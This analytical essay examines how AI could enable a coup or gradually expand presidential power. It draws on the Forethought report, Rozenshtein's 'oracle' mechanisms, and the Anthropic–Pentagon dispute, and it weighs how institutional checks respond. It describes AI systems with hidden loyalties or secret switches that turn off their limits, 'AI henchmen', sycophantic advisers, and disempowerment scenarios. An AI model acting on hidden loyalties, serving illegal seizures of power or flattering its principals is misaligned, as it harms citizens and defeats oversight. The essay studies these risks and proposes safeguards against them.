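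Developers could also train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened young soldier. But in a human army, thousands of soldiers each decide whether to obey, and plotters cannot be sure what they will do. Copies of a single AI system would probably all respond the same way, and someone with access to the system could find out beforehand what they would do.

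A leak depends on someone who knows about a plan and objects to it. The public learned of Bush's wiretapping and the bulk collection of phone records from such people. Davidson thinks that if a company told its staff about a planned coup and asked them to keep quiet, the plan would soon fail. If AI systems did the work, perhaps only two or three people would know. The report therefore recommends that AI systems alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Leaks would matter less against a president acting openly, since the public would already know most of the facts and would be arguing about whether his actions were legal.

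Courts could do little after a successful seizure. Truman returned the steel mills because he accepted the Supreme Court's authority, but a president who had seized power with AI would have no reason to accept it. Judges might have more influence earlier, while the government was deciding whose orders military AI should follow. Even then, they would need a plaintiff with standing, and it is hard to see who could show a concrete injury before anyone had used the AI. In one of the report's scenarios, the judges get a say but give in to the head of state and let him automate the executive branch.

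Congress's powers are strongest before a seizure. Either chamber can refuse to pay for robot soldiers until the president accepts conditions on who commands them, and the two-year limit on army appropriations gives it regular chances to do so. After a seizure, an impeachment would remove the president only if the people or machines with the weapons complied with the verdict. The ban on spending without an appropriation would be just as fragile, since it relies on officials refusing to make illegal payments.

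Voters can check a president only if an election takes place and the loser leaves office. Automating the federal government would not replace the county clerks who count the votes, but a president with a loyal army could stop the count or ignore it. People could then strike or protest. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if AI did all the work and all the fighting. That would require automating almost the entire economy, which is much harder than automating a few battalions. Until then, a regime that lost the country's cooperation could meet the same fate as Ghana's military government.

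### Could opponents stop it?

The strongest case for optimism comes from Singh's account of how coups succeed. Plotters win when everyone believes that everyone else has given in, and that belief would be very hard to create in the United States. Robots surrounding the Capitol would be unmistakable, and would give Republicans and Democrats who had disagreed about tariffs or inspectors general a common enemy. The plotters would also have to silence fifty governors, hundreds of judges and most of the press at the same time. A single governor who denounced the coup on television, with state police standing behind her, might be enough to show everyone that it had not yet won. The resistance to Trump's election plans, including from officials in Republican states, suggests that people in these positions would act.

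Rival AI developers would be another obstacle. Davidson thinks that having even two independent companies would greatly reduce the risk. Each could check the other's models for hidden loyalties, and the army could let one company's system shut down a robot controlled by the other's. 80,000 Hours adds that AI may never become powerful enough for a coup, and that most powerful people would lose from one and try to prevent it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis from October 2026, argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts that outcome must also explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

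Most of the abuses that American institutions reversed had already begun, and the reversals worked because presidents still obeyed those institutions. Nixon, for instance, handed over his tapes. A successful seizure of power would end that obedience, so the record contains no evidence that anyone could reverse it.

Optimists can reply that the attempt would fail long before then, and they may be right about a general who tried it tomorrow with human soldiers. Their argument is weaker for a president who had spent several years preparing, because opponents unite against a seizure much more readily than against the steps that lead to it. A contract for robots or a disputed reading of the commander-in-chief clause would look like ordinary politics, and members of Congress would probably divide by party, as they did over Iran. Dispersed power also offers incomplete protection. If a governor resisted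 a coup, the president could try to take control of the state's National Guard, as Trump did in California.

The preparation might at least be slow. In an interview with Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi pointed out that armed forces usually take a long time to buy new technology, partly because existing suppliers resist it. Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about four or five years, and that slowness could make matters worse because an army with little practice in vetting AI might have to deploy it in a hurry once a rival had. The worry is reasonable, but a slow start would still give Congress several budgets in which to set conditions.

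### The proposed safeguards and an early test

Most of the safeguards in the Forethought report are meant to ensure that a coup would still need many people's cooperation. No one person should be able to command enough military AI to seize power, so orders should pass through several officers or need their joint approval. The armed forces should buy from several independent developers. AI systems should follow the law, and independent auditors should check them for hidden loyalties. Companies should have security measures that even their top executives cannot bypass, and should tell legislators from all major parties what their systems can do. The report also advises against merging AI development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

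They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But they think many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards would help. They also point out that changing some safeguards requires another party's consent. For instance, a government cannot rewrite an AI company's terms of service on its own.

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic tested that last claim in 2026. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. In March, Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a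 "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that in August Judge Rita Lin ruled one designation unlawful and a violation of the company's constitutional rights. In September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the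 case in October, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to do so.

Forethought was right that the government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms by itself. But it could exclude the company and look for a supplier with fewer conditions, so such terms are an effective safeguard only if enough developers insist on similar ones. The Pentagon's wording would not permit an illegal seizure of power, but the executive branch's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what was lawful, which is the weakness Ackerman identified.

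Letting companies set the limits has a drawback, because company leaders are among the people the report warns about most. Conversely, 80,000 Hours notes that closer government oversight of AI companies could make a coup by officials easier. Its article also warns that publicising the risk might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them to do so before a rival does.

Training AI to follow the law is hard because the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis. Filan also objected that illegal acts are sometimes good, and that the United States began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson agreed that this was a problem. The designers of an automated army would have to decide in advance, perhaps without realising it, which side the army would take if a state tried to secede. He suggested that AI could predict how Supreme Court justices would rule if acting reasonably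 and in good faith.

Much would depend on whether the AI follows a statute's words or predicts how the courts will rule. When Rebecca Slaughter was dismissed in March 2025, an AI personnel system that followed the words of the statute would have refused to process the dismissal. A system that predicted the Supreme Court's decision might have processed it, and the Court upheld the dismissal fifteen months later. Law-following AI could therefore stop a president from doing what the courts forbid, but it would not stop an expansion of power that they approve.

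Hadshar has since put more emphasis on dangers that don't require a coup. She told 80,000 Hours that she remains very concerned about military seizures but expects "messier and more continuous dynamics" to matter a good deal too, including extreme wealth and the public's declining ability to understand what is happening. Davidson also takes these dynamics seriously but considers them less important than she does.

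## AI-enabled power as gradual growth of the presidency

AI could also make presidents much more powerful without a coup. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) starts from Schlesinger's book and argues that practical limits have restrained presidents more than law has. Harry Truman described such limits in 1952, when he predicted that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that "nothing will happen". Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove these limits within a few years, mostly under existing law and without being smarter than people. Of the five mechanisms he describes, four would increase what presidents can do, and the fifth would increase their control over the officials who act for them.

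### More use of existing powers

Courts have usually deferred to presidents in emergencies. According to Rozenshtein, this deference was limited because emergencies were rare and temporary. AI could change this by letting foreign adversaries repeatedly attack power grids, banks and water systems. In his example, the president responds to one such attack by invoking several emergency laws, and AI begins to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes in 48 hours but the surveillance continues, and the next emergency adds to it. Eventually the president's AI systems might judge what counts as an emergency.

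This limit was already weaker than he suggests, as the long-running emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis shows. The courts may also be less deferential than he expects. He mentions Trump's emergency tariffs as a current use of these powers, but the Supreme Court struck them down four months after the lecture. Still, judges would probably defer more to a president responding to a real attack on the grid than to one imposing tariffs over the trade deficit.

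Federal law contains far more crimes and regulations than officials can enforce, so prosecutors and agencies must choose their cases. If AI could detect every violation, they would no longer have to. Rozenshtein imagines a single system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and starts a case against each. The president could argue that the duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" permits or even requires this. The overall punishment would be harsher than Congress intended, because legislators set heavy penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore most minor offences.

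After detecting an immigration violation, the government still has to find the person, hold a hearing and carry out a deportation, and AI does less to speed up those steps. Rozenshtein acknowledges that uniform enforcement could also be fairer, since it treats the same offence the same way whoever commits it. But selective enforcement might be more useful to a president. Once a system has found some violation by almost everyone, officials can pursue the people who annoy the White House and truthfully say that those people broke the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses political opponents for tax audits and leaves no record of a deliberate decision for a court to examine.

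Government messaging used to require money and staff time, which limited its volume. The First Amendment does not limit what the government itself says. AI can write millions of messages for almost nothing and tailor each one to its reader. In Rozenshtein's example, a presidential scandal breaks in 2027. A parent in Ohio who worries about crime sees posts that cite invented local statistics and claim that Congress's investigation threatens police funding. A law student next door reads that the same investigation is a partisan witch hunt that undermines due process. The White House also persuades social media companies to show people less of the hearings.

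This is the most speculative of the five mechanisms. 80,000 Hours shares the concern but notes that people may already resist persuasion quite well, and that AI may not be much better than humans at persuading them. Rozenshtein calls Trump the "undisputed master of social media", yet Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in 2026. That is only weak evidence that voters resist persuasion, because a large social media audience is a much cruder tool than a personal message to every voter. The pressure on social media companies would also be easier to challenge in court, since officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech.

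In national security, Congress and the courts have always struggled with secrecy, but they could at least question the people who made a decision, and operations usually took long enough for somebody to object. Rozenshtein borrows law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for AI systems that even their designers cannot fully explain, used inside secret government programmes. In his example, a foreign military's AI probes the electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. An American system detects the probe in milliseconds, decides that blocking it would not be enough, and disrupts the foreign military's networks within three minutes. An officer is told at 3:51, the president hears at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from CNN later that day.

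This story is an odd example of presidential power because the president decides nothing in it. Congress has lost its chance to object, but the president has also lost control, and whoever wrote the system's instructions made the important choices. A president could prevent this by requiring a person to approve every counterattack, but that would slow the response, and the government wants to move faster. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported in June that Trump had also called for closer partnerships with AI companies.

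### An oracle in every agency

Even after *Slaughter*, a president can dismiss only those officials he knows are resisting. Rozenshtein estimates that the executive branch has nearly three million employees and thinks even the most diligent presidents can follow only 20 or 30 issues closely. On everything else, officials can delay an order or interpret it narrowly, or they may not know what the president wants.

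The president could first use AI to learn more about what federal employees are doing. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation and used an AI model from Meta to sort the replies. Another email asked employees what they had done that week, so that AI could help assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein later said he didn't know how far DOGE had got with this, and that the organisation was largely a shambles. But he thinks the same method would work on every email and memo in the government, and could be used to look for signs of disloyalty.

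The next step would be to train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it could predict what the president would want. Rozenshtein calls this "TrumpGPT". Staff would regularly show the president a sample of its answers and correct any that were wrong. In December 2025, Rozenshtein discussed the idea with Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* and described the model as an "oracle" that officials would have to consult before acting.

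One of his examples is a rule about permits for building on wetlands. Suppose a scientist at the Environmental Protection Agency is drafting the part that specifies which seasonal streams the rule protects. She reads the statute and the research and decides to include most of them. Today her supervisor and the agency's lawyers would review the draft, and a political appointee might look at it briefly. The president has probably never thought about seasonal streams, so the scientist's decision has a good chance of standing.

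With the oracle, she has to submit the draft before it can go further. The president has never mentioned seasonal streams, but he has promised cheaper energy and faster pipelines in dozens of speeches. The model predicts from these speeches that he would want the rule to cover fewer streams, so it gives the draft a low score and suggests a narrower definition. The scientist can accept the change or write a justification, which will go to a political appointee with her name on it. Most people in her position would accept. If this decision is in the White House's sample, the president reads two lines about pipelines and approves it. The rule has changed without anyone giving the scientist an order or threatening her job.

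The law would still offer some protection. The agency would have to publish the proposed rule, respond to public comments, and give reasons that fit the statute and the evidence. A court could strike down the rule if the agency didn't. But the people suing would see only the reasons the agency published, and might never learn that the definition came from a model's prediction about the president.

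Goldsmith doubted that the government was competent to build such a system in the next three to five years. He also asked how it would have handled the second strike on the boat in September 2025, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein agreed that Trump's preferences are unstable. He guessed that Trump would have approved the strike if he could have been sure of avoiding bad publicity, which no person or model could have guaranteed. But he thought an oracle would be least useful for such prominent decisions, because senior staff already work hard to find out what the president wants. It would matter more for the many minor decisions that officials now make without asking anyone. Even if imperfect, it would help there as long as it followed the president's wishes more closely than those officials do.

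He also suggested a simpler system that would be easy to build now, a model that scores every asylum application. A president could set it to reject nearly everyone or to accept many more people. Such a model seems a more realistic worry than a single oracle for the whole government. It wouldn't have to predict what the president thinks, and changing one setting would affect thousands of applicants, who would each have to contest their own case.

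Goldsmith thought that a president who relied on an oracle might also lose the benefits of deliberation, because officials who argue with one another often bring up facts the president didn't know. A well-informed president might therefore want several models, trained on the views of trusted experts in each department. Both men thought that using several models would strengthen presidential control even more than a single oracle would.

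*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that presidents would gain more from using AI to bring information up to the Oval Office than from using it to send their preferences down. DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, imagines one system that advises the president personally, drawing on separate AI agents for defence, diplomacy, the economy and other areas. He points out that the CIA badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba during the missile crisis. A system that combined all the available intelligence might have given Kennedy a better estimate, and could also have compared his options.

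Few laws would restrict this adviser, because most current rules on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president need not follow. DiNapoli does find some limits. The Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches would still apply to the data, and Congress could refuse to fund the system unless it preserved a record of the president's questions and its answers. Some decisions, such as whether to sign a bill, belong to the president personally, so it might be unlawful to leave them to a machine.

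His claim that such a model is inevitable rests mostly on how many chief executives and federal employees already use AI, which makes the model likely but not certain. It is also less of an alternative to TrumpGPT than he implies, since a president needs to know what agencies are doing to direct them. The bigger risk, which DiNapoli mentions only briefly, may be that AI systems tend to tell users what they want to hear, so a president who relied on one could become more powerful but worse informed.

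### Would voters get more of what they voted for?

Goldsmith asked why this would be bad, since voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, and closer control might make government more democratic if the AI obeyed the law. Rozenshtein had anticipated this question in his lecture. He said that if the Supreme Court is right that a nationwide election entitles the president to control officials, it is hard to see what would be wrong with a system that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions. He regards this as the absurd but logical conclusion of the unitary executive theory, and as a reason to reconsider it. He thinks a balance between the president, Congress and a partly independent civil service better reflects the public's wishes.

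The democratic argument is good when the president campaigned on an issue and officials are quietly obstructing the result. It is much weaker for the wetlands rule, because no voter chose the narrower definition and the president may have done no more than approve a two-line summary. An oracle would in one sense make it fairer to blame the president for what officials do, because the president could have stopped almost anything. But it would also lead to thousands of decisions in the president's name that neither the president nor the voters knew about.

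### What human officials do besides following orders

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, describe four things the country could lose if AI systems replaced many officials. One is the refusal of unlawful orders. Employees have some legal protection if they refuse to break the law and may face prosecution under the next president if they obey, and they also have consciences and reputations. An AI system has none of these reasons to refuse unless someone designs it to.

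A second loss would be whistleblowing. Employees and soldiers have exposed many abuses, including the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam. AI systems that handle secrets will be built to keep them, so officials may give these systems their most controversial work.

Courts could also lose the time they need to act. A judge can stop a deportation or a grant cancellation if someone sues before it takes effect. If AI completes ten thousand such actions overnight, people can only seek a remedy afterward, and damages are hard to win from the federal government. Timing can matter even without AI, as it did when the withheld foreign aid expired in 2025.

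Finally, it may become hard to prove who was responsible for an act. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that if an AI system hacked a rival politician's computer, investigators might not be able to trace the attack to the government. AI could also make responsibility easier to prove, because software can log every instruction it receives, whereas two officials talking in a corridor leave no record. But the logs are useful only if someone outside the executive branch can read them.

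All four losses depend on how the government designs and buys its AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues offer their article mainly as a research agenda, asking whether executive AI could report wrongdoing to Congress automatically, comply with court orders as soon as judges issue them, or let another system audit it without revealing secrets. They also ask whether people should be able to sue for damages when an AI system violates their rights. They do not oppose AI in government, and some of them would like a great deal of it.

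O'Keefe and colleagues propose, among other things, giving the other branches better AI. It could help Congress draft precise laws quickly and give judges expertise closer to that of the agencies, which would weaken the case for judges deferring to agencies. Better AI would help with investigations, where a committee's staff may face millions of pages of records. It would help less with legislation, because when Congress fails to restrain a president, it usually lacks the votes rather than the drafting skill. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a single president can put a new technology to use more decisively than 535 legislators can.

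O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that Congress pay only for AI agents that refuse to break the law, and require the government to prove that agents meet this standard before using them for surveillance, policing or prosecution. They contrast such systems with "AI henchmen", which would do anything for their principal. Congress can withhold money without overriding a veto, so the proposal is more practical than most reforms. But it leaves difficult questions open, including which laws to cover and how to rule out a secret phrase that switches the limits off. The Supreme Court might also decide that such a requirement interferes with the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

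Laws written for people may not suit AI either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when one person does them but harmful when AI does them at superhuman speed or on a huge scale, and that many laws depend on a person's intent. Law-following AI would also do little against Rozenshtein's five mechanisms, which he says fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine.

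His other remedies include an independent inspector general for AI, a rule that emergencies expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, and a requirement that a person approve critical decisions. He acknowledges that a president could veto the laws or interpret them narrowly, and that the people approving decisions might approve everything.

### How much AI agencies use now

The federal government's AI inventory for 2025, released in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI. That is 69 per cent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 per cent because it uses a lower figure for 2024. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. For example, NASA's total rose from 18 to 425 largely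 because the agency started listing research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

Many of these uses help with office work, science or medical care, and most are nothing like an oracle. Among the uses whose stage of development Brookings could determine, nearly 60 per cent were still pilots or at an earlier stage. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of these, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Agencies are supposed to describe how they test and monitor these high-impact systems, but Brookings found some of this information missing for more than 85 per cent of the systems in operation.

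The phrase "principal basis" excludes many uses that the Biden administration's rules had covered, since those rules applied to any AI that significantly influenced an outcome. Under the newer definition, 32 uses lost their high-risk label, including software that sorts threats for FBI field offices. In August 2026 the government's personnel office said that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category too, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The wetlands oracle might also fall outside it, since the scientist would formally make the decision.

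The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and DOGE's projects, so it contains no information about the double black box. Agencies also do not have to list every use of ordinary commercial software, under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). That is a large gap, because more than three quarters of the largest agencies have given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

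A modest version of the fifth mechanism is already in use. FedScoop reports that the Administration for Children and Families has two AI tools for finding grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. Eric Ueland, the White House budget official whom Trump later nominated as comptroller general, suggested using AI to keep agencies' work consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent". Every administration enforces its executive orders, and these tools apply written policy rather than predictions of what the president wants. But they let a small staff check far more documents than it could read.

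Several obstacles slow agencies' adoption of AI. According to Brookings, fewer than 3 per cent of the technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016 mention AI skills. Agencies begin planning their budgets 18 months ahead, and many managers avoid risk. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch and that government will probably continue to lag behind business. The technology itself is less of an obstacle. Rozenshtein expected AI to produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030 at the latest, and it was doing so by 2026.

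Slow adoption gives Congress time to set rules, but it does not guarantee careful adoption. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) quotes an Agriculture Department technology official who said that staff cuts had made human review of AI impractical. A staff shortage can delay a new system and also leave nobody to check it once it is running.

### Harm that nobody plans

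Rozenshtein's argument belongs to a wider debate about whether AI could do catastrophic harm gradually. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" risk, in which a sudden event ends or permanently cripples civilisation, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the accumulative risk to a frog in slowly heating water. Her scenario, set in 2040, combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic upheaval and rights violations, each of which makes the others harder to deal with.

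Her theory does not quite describe gradual growth, because a presidency can become more powerful without ending in collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) comes closer. It argues that governments serve people partly because voters can remove them, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. States that live on oil money depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI did most of the government's work, a democracy might also listen to its citizens less. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because each government would automate to save money, keep up with its rivals and have more obedient staff. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to work out which laws to pass and even what existing law means.

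Hadshar described an American version in her interview with Qureshi. She expects Americans to keep the vote, but in her scenario political parties use AI to help choose candidates, and the AI is biased towards the companies that built it. Most people no longer have jobs, so they vote for whoever offers the best payments from the state, and they are content because they are getting richer. A small group of company owners decides foreign policy and investment. The bias might be deliberate, but 80,000 Hours notes it could also arise because nobody thought carefully about how the systems were trained. Hadshar still worries more about powerful people who pursue control deliberately.

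These accounts disagree about who would gain power. For Rozenshtein it is the president, for Hadshar mostly a few companies and their owners, and for Kulveit and colleagues it may eventually be no human. A president who approves an oracle's decisions after reading only short summaries could move from the first outcome to the third without noticing.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios assume a passive public. He argues that in both Kasirzadeh's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*, changes reinforce one another and almost nothing counteracts them. New technology has often met organised resistance, from the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The people AI displaces may also be skilled professionals who are good at organising. Jedlička thinks the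 mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off major conflict before the technology arrives, and that countries with different institutions will develop differently.

He is right that a smooth slide is unlikely, but resistance often fails, and he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI-run security forces to predict and suppress it. The United States of 2026 is far from that situation, since its police and soldiers are still human and the federal government gets most of its money from taxes on people's incomes and wages.

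## Whether checks catch sudden moves better than gradual ones

In February 1937, Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to a Supreme Court that kept striking down his laws. His party held more than three quarters of the Senate, but senators shelved the plan that July by 70 votes to 20. Four years later, he had chosen seven of the nine justices by filling vacancies as they arose. This fits the view that checks catch sudden moves and miss gradual ones, although the gradual change arguably didn't call for a check, because the Constitution tells presidents to fill vacancies.

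If checks generally catch sudden moves better than gradual ones, American history is more reassuring about an AI-enabled coup than about a presidency that AI strengthens a little at a time. There are good reasons to expect this pattern, but quite a few cases break it.

### Why an open act is easier to stop

A lawsuit needs a plaintiff, and an open act usually harms someone who can sue. Truman's order named the steel companies whose mills he was seizing, and their lawyers were looking for a judge within hours. If a president tells agencies to consult an AI model on more and more of their decisions, each use may harm somebody slightly. A court that hears a complaint about one use will rule on that use, and nobody can sue over the agencies' growing reliance on the model.

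To resist together, opponents must also agree on which act crosses the line. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated the policing of officials as a coordination problem among citizens. Someone who resists alone takes a risk and achieves little, so most people will act only if they expect others to join them. Nearly everyone would agree that tanks outside the Capitol cross the line. But if a president makes twenty modest changes to how the government uses AI, one critic may object to the third and another to the eleventh, and neither will have much support. In Weingast's theory, limits on officials last only while it is in the officials' own interest to respect them, and scattered opponents give a president little reason to do so.

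Party loyalty may work in the same direction. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that checks depend more on competition between parties than between branches. When one party controls both Congress and the White House, its members have little reason to fight their own president. They can easily stay loyal while his power grows gradually, because no single step seems worth a quarrel. An open seizure of power could force them to choose, as Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court forced Democrats to. But after Trump tried to overturn the 2020 election and his supporters stormed the Capitol, the Senate needed 17 Republican votes to convict him and got seven.

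Repetition can also change the law itself. In *United States v. Midwest Oil* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld President Taft's order closing oil-bearing public land to private claims, although a statute had opened it. Presidents had issued more than 250 similar orders over some eighty years without an objection from Congress, and the Court treated this acquiescence as consent. A challenge to the first of those orders would have been much stronger. Long acquiescence does not always favour presidents or bind the justices, however. In *Slaughter*, the majority gave little weight to presidents' long acceptance of independent commissions.

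### A standard that moves with the president

An invented example shows how much a check depends on what people compare a president with. Suppose the check is triggered when presidential power rises more than 10 units above the level that judges, legislators or voters regard as normal. Power starts at 100 and grows by 3 units a year.

| Year | Presidential power | Gap if the reference stays at 100 | Gap if the reference catches up every year |
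|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 106 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 109 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 112 | 12 (the check fires) | 3 |

The check fires in year four if its reference is fixed, but if the reference catches up with power every year, the check never fires, even after twenty years, when power has reached 160. A jump of 12 units in a single year would trigger the check in both cases.

People probably adjust partly to each change. If their reference point closes a fixed share of the gap before each new step of 3, the gap climbs towards 3 divided by that share. When the share is a fifth, the gap grows from 3 to 5.4, 7.3, 8.9 and then 10.1, so the check fires in year five. When the share is half, the gap never reaches 6. The check eventually fires only if the share is below 30 per cent, so a small difference in how quickly people get used to changes can decide whether it fires at all.

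Written rules help keep the standard fixed, because a judge can compare an order with the words of a statute instead of with what Congress has tolerated, which shifts over time. Expiry dates help too, because they make Congress vote on a whole power instead of the latest addition to it. Even with a fixed standard, a court may undo only the most recent step. If it cancels the increase of year four, power falls from 112 to 109, and the president can try again from there.

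A moving reference point can also reward a president who begins with something outrageous. *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo and Prato, 2021) models a leader who first challenges democratic norms and then decides how far to go. The challenge makes citizens expect the worst, so they feel relieved if the leader partly retreats. For example, a voter might score a normal year at 10, a partial power grab at 6 and a complete one at 0. If the leader announces a grab and the voter thinks the partial and complete versions equally likely, the voter expects a 3. A partial grab beats that expectation by 3 points. If relief counts double, it adds 6 points, and the voter rates the partial grab at 12, higher than the normal year. Grillo and Prato offer the example of Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister until 2019, who clashed with judges and the country's president and did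 not get his way. Support for his party almost doubled in little over a year.

In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) tested whether the order of undemocratic steps matters. In January 2024, 4,234 Americans read about an imaginary governor who shared their party and their views on policy. For about three quarters of them, the governor took the same six steps, three months apart, in one of three orders. The mildest step barred election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities, and the worst was a proposal to abolish the state's bipartisan election commission. After each step, respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor immediately.

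When the worst act came first, 52 per cent voted for removal immediately, compared with 30 per cent when the mildest came first. A second act raised these shares to about 68 and 46 per cent. By the sixth act the difference had vanished, and 18 to 19 per cent had never voted to remove the governor, whatever the order. Starting small delayed the response without preventing it, which looks more like a reference point that moves slowly than one that adjusts fully after each act. The result also fits poorly with the idea that a leader gains by starting with a shocking act, although none of the governors retreated, as the leader in Grillo and Prato's model can.

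The experiment made it easier for respondents to defend democracy than real life would. They read all six steps in one sitting, in neutral language, without the excuses a real governor would offer. They could also vote for removal every three months, which nobody can do to a president. Yeung varied the order of the steps but not their pace, so the study cannot show how voters would respond to the same changes spread over twenty years and three presidents.

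### Cases that break the pattern

Some open abuses have lasted for years. Roosevelt publicly signed the order that led to the internment of Japanese Americans, newspapers reported it, and the camps stayed open for most of the war. Everyone had the signal that Weingast's theory requires, but most people with the power to object approved of the policy, and its victims had few political allies. Trump's dismissal of the inspectors general was just as visible, and they did not get their jobs back even after a court ruled it illegal.

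Almost all of the seventeen episodes compared earlier were distinct acts or programmes, so they cannot show that checks work better against sudden moves than gradual ones. Gradual growth seldom produces an event that a historian would list. The episodes do show that checks often fail even when a move is public, as they did against the withheld aid and the war with Iran.

However, courts sometimes reverse slow growth in executive power. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* ruling, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, even if they would have read it differently. Courts applied this rule in thousands of cases, and presidents of both parties used it to base new policies on old statutes. Herring fishing companies later sued over a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron*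 and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means.

That was a real retrenchment, since it applies to every agency and every future president. But it is a poor example of a check being triggered, because the justices acted after forty years when new colleagues who had never liked the rule joined them, not because deference had passed some limit. Their task was also unusually easy, since courts had created the deference and could end it themselves. Much of the power the executive lost went to judges, so Congress did not regain what Schlesinger thought it had given away.

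*Loper Bright* therefore suggests instead that whether a power shrinks depends on who can take it back. A court can withdraw its own deference, and Congress can let a temporary power lapse by doing nothing. Power under a permanent statute is much harder to take back, whether presidents stretched the statute in a week or over fifty years. Speed still affects whether anyone notices the change, but a check also has to reverse it.

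### Collapse and decay in other democracies

Other countries offer more cases than the United States does. In *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, Huq and Ginsburg (2018) distinguish "authoritarian reversion", a rapid and nearly complete collapse, from "constitutional retrogression", a slow decay of elections, free speech and the rule of law together. A reversion usually happens through a military coup or an abuse of emergency powers. In a retrogression, each change may look harmless or even sensible, and the damage comes from their combined effect.

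They report that about 75 democracies had collapsed quickly by 2005. To estimate how often democracies decay without collapsing, they looked for falls in countries' scores on Polity, a 21-point scale of democracy, and left out countries that became outright autocracies. They found 37 declines in 25 countries, or roughly one country in eight.

Huq and Ginsburg are more interested in the trend than in these totals, which might suggest that collapse is the greater danger. They cite the political scientist Gero Erdmann, who studied 52 cases between 1974 and 2008 in which a democracy slid towards authoritarian rule. Only four or five ended in authoritarian rule (the article's figures differ slightly), most of them before 1989. Huq and Ginsburg conclude that the risk of a sudden collapse in the United States is small, while the risk of gradual decay is "clear and present".

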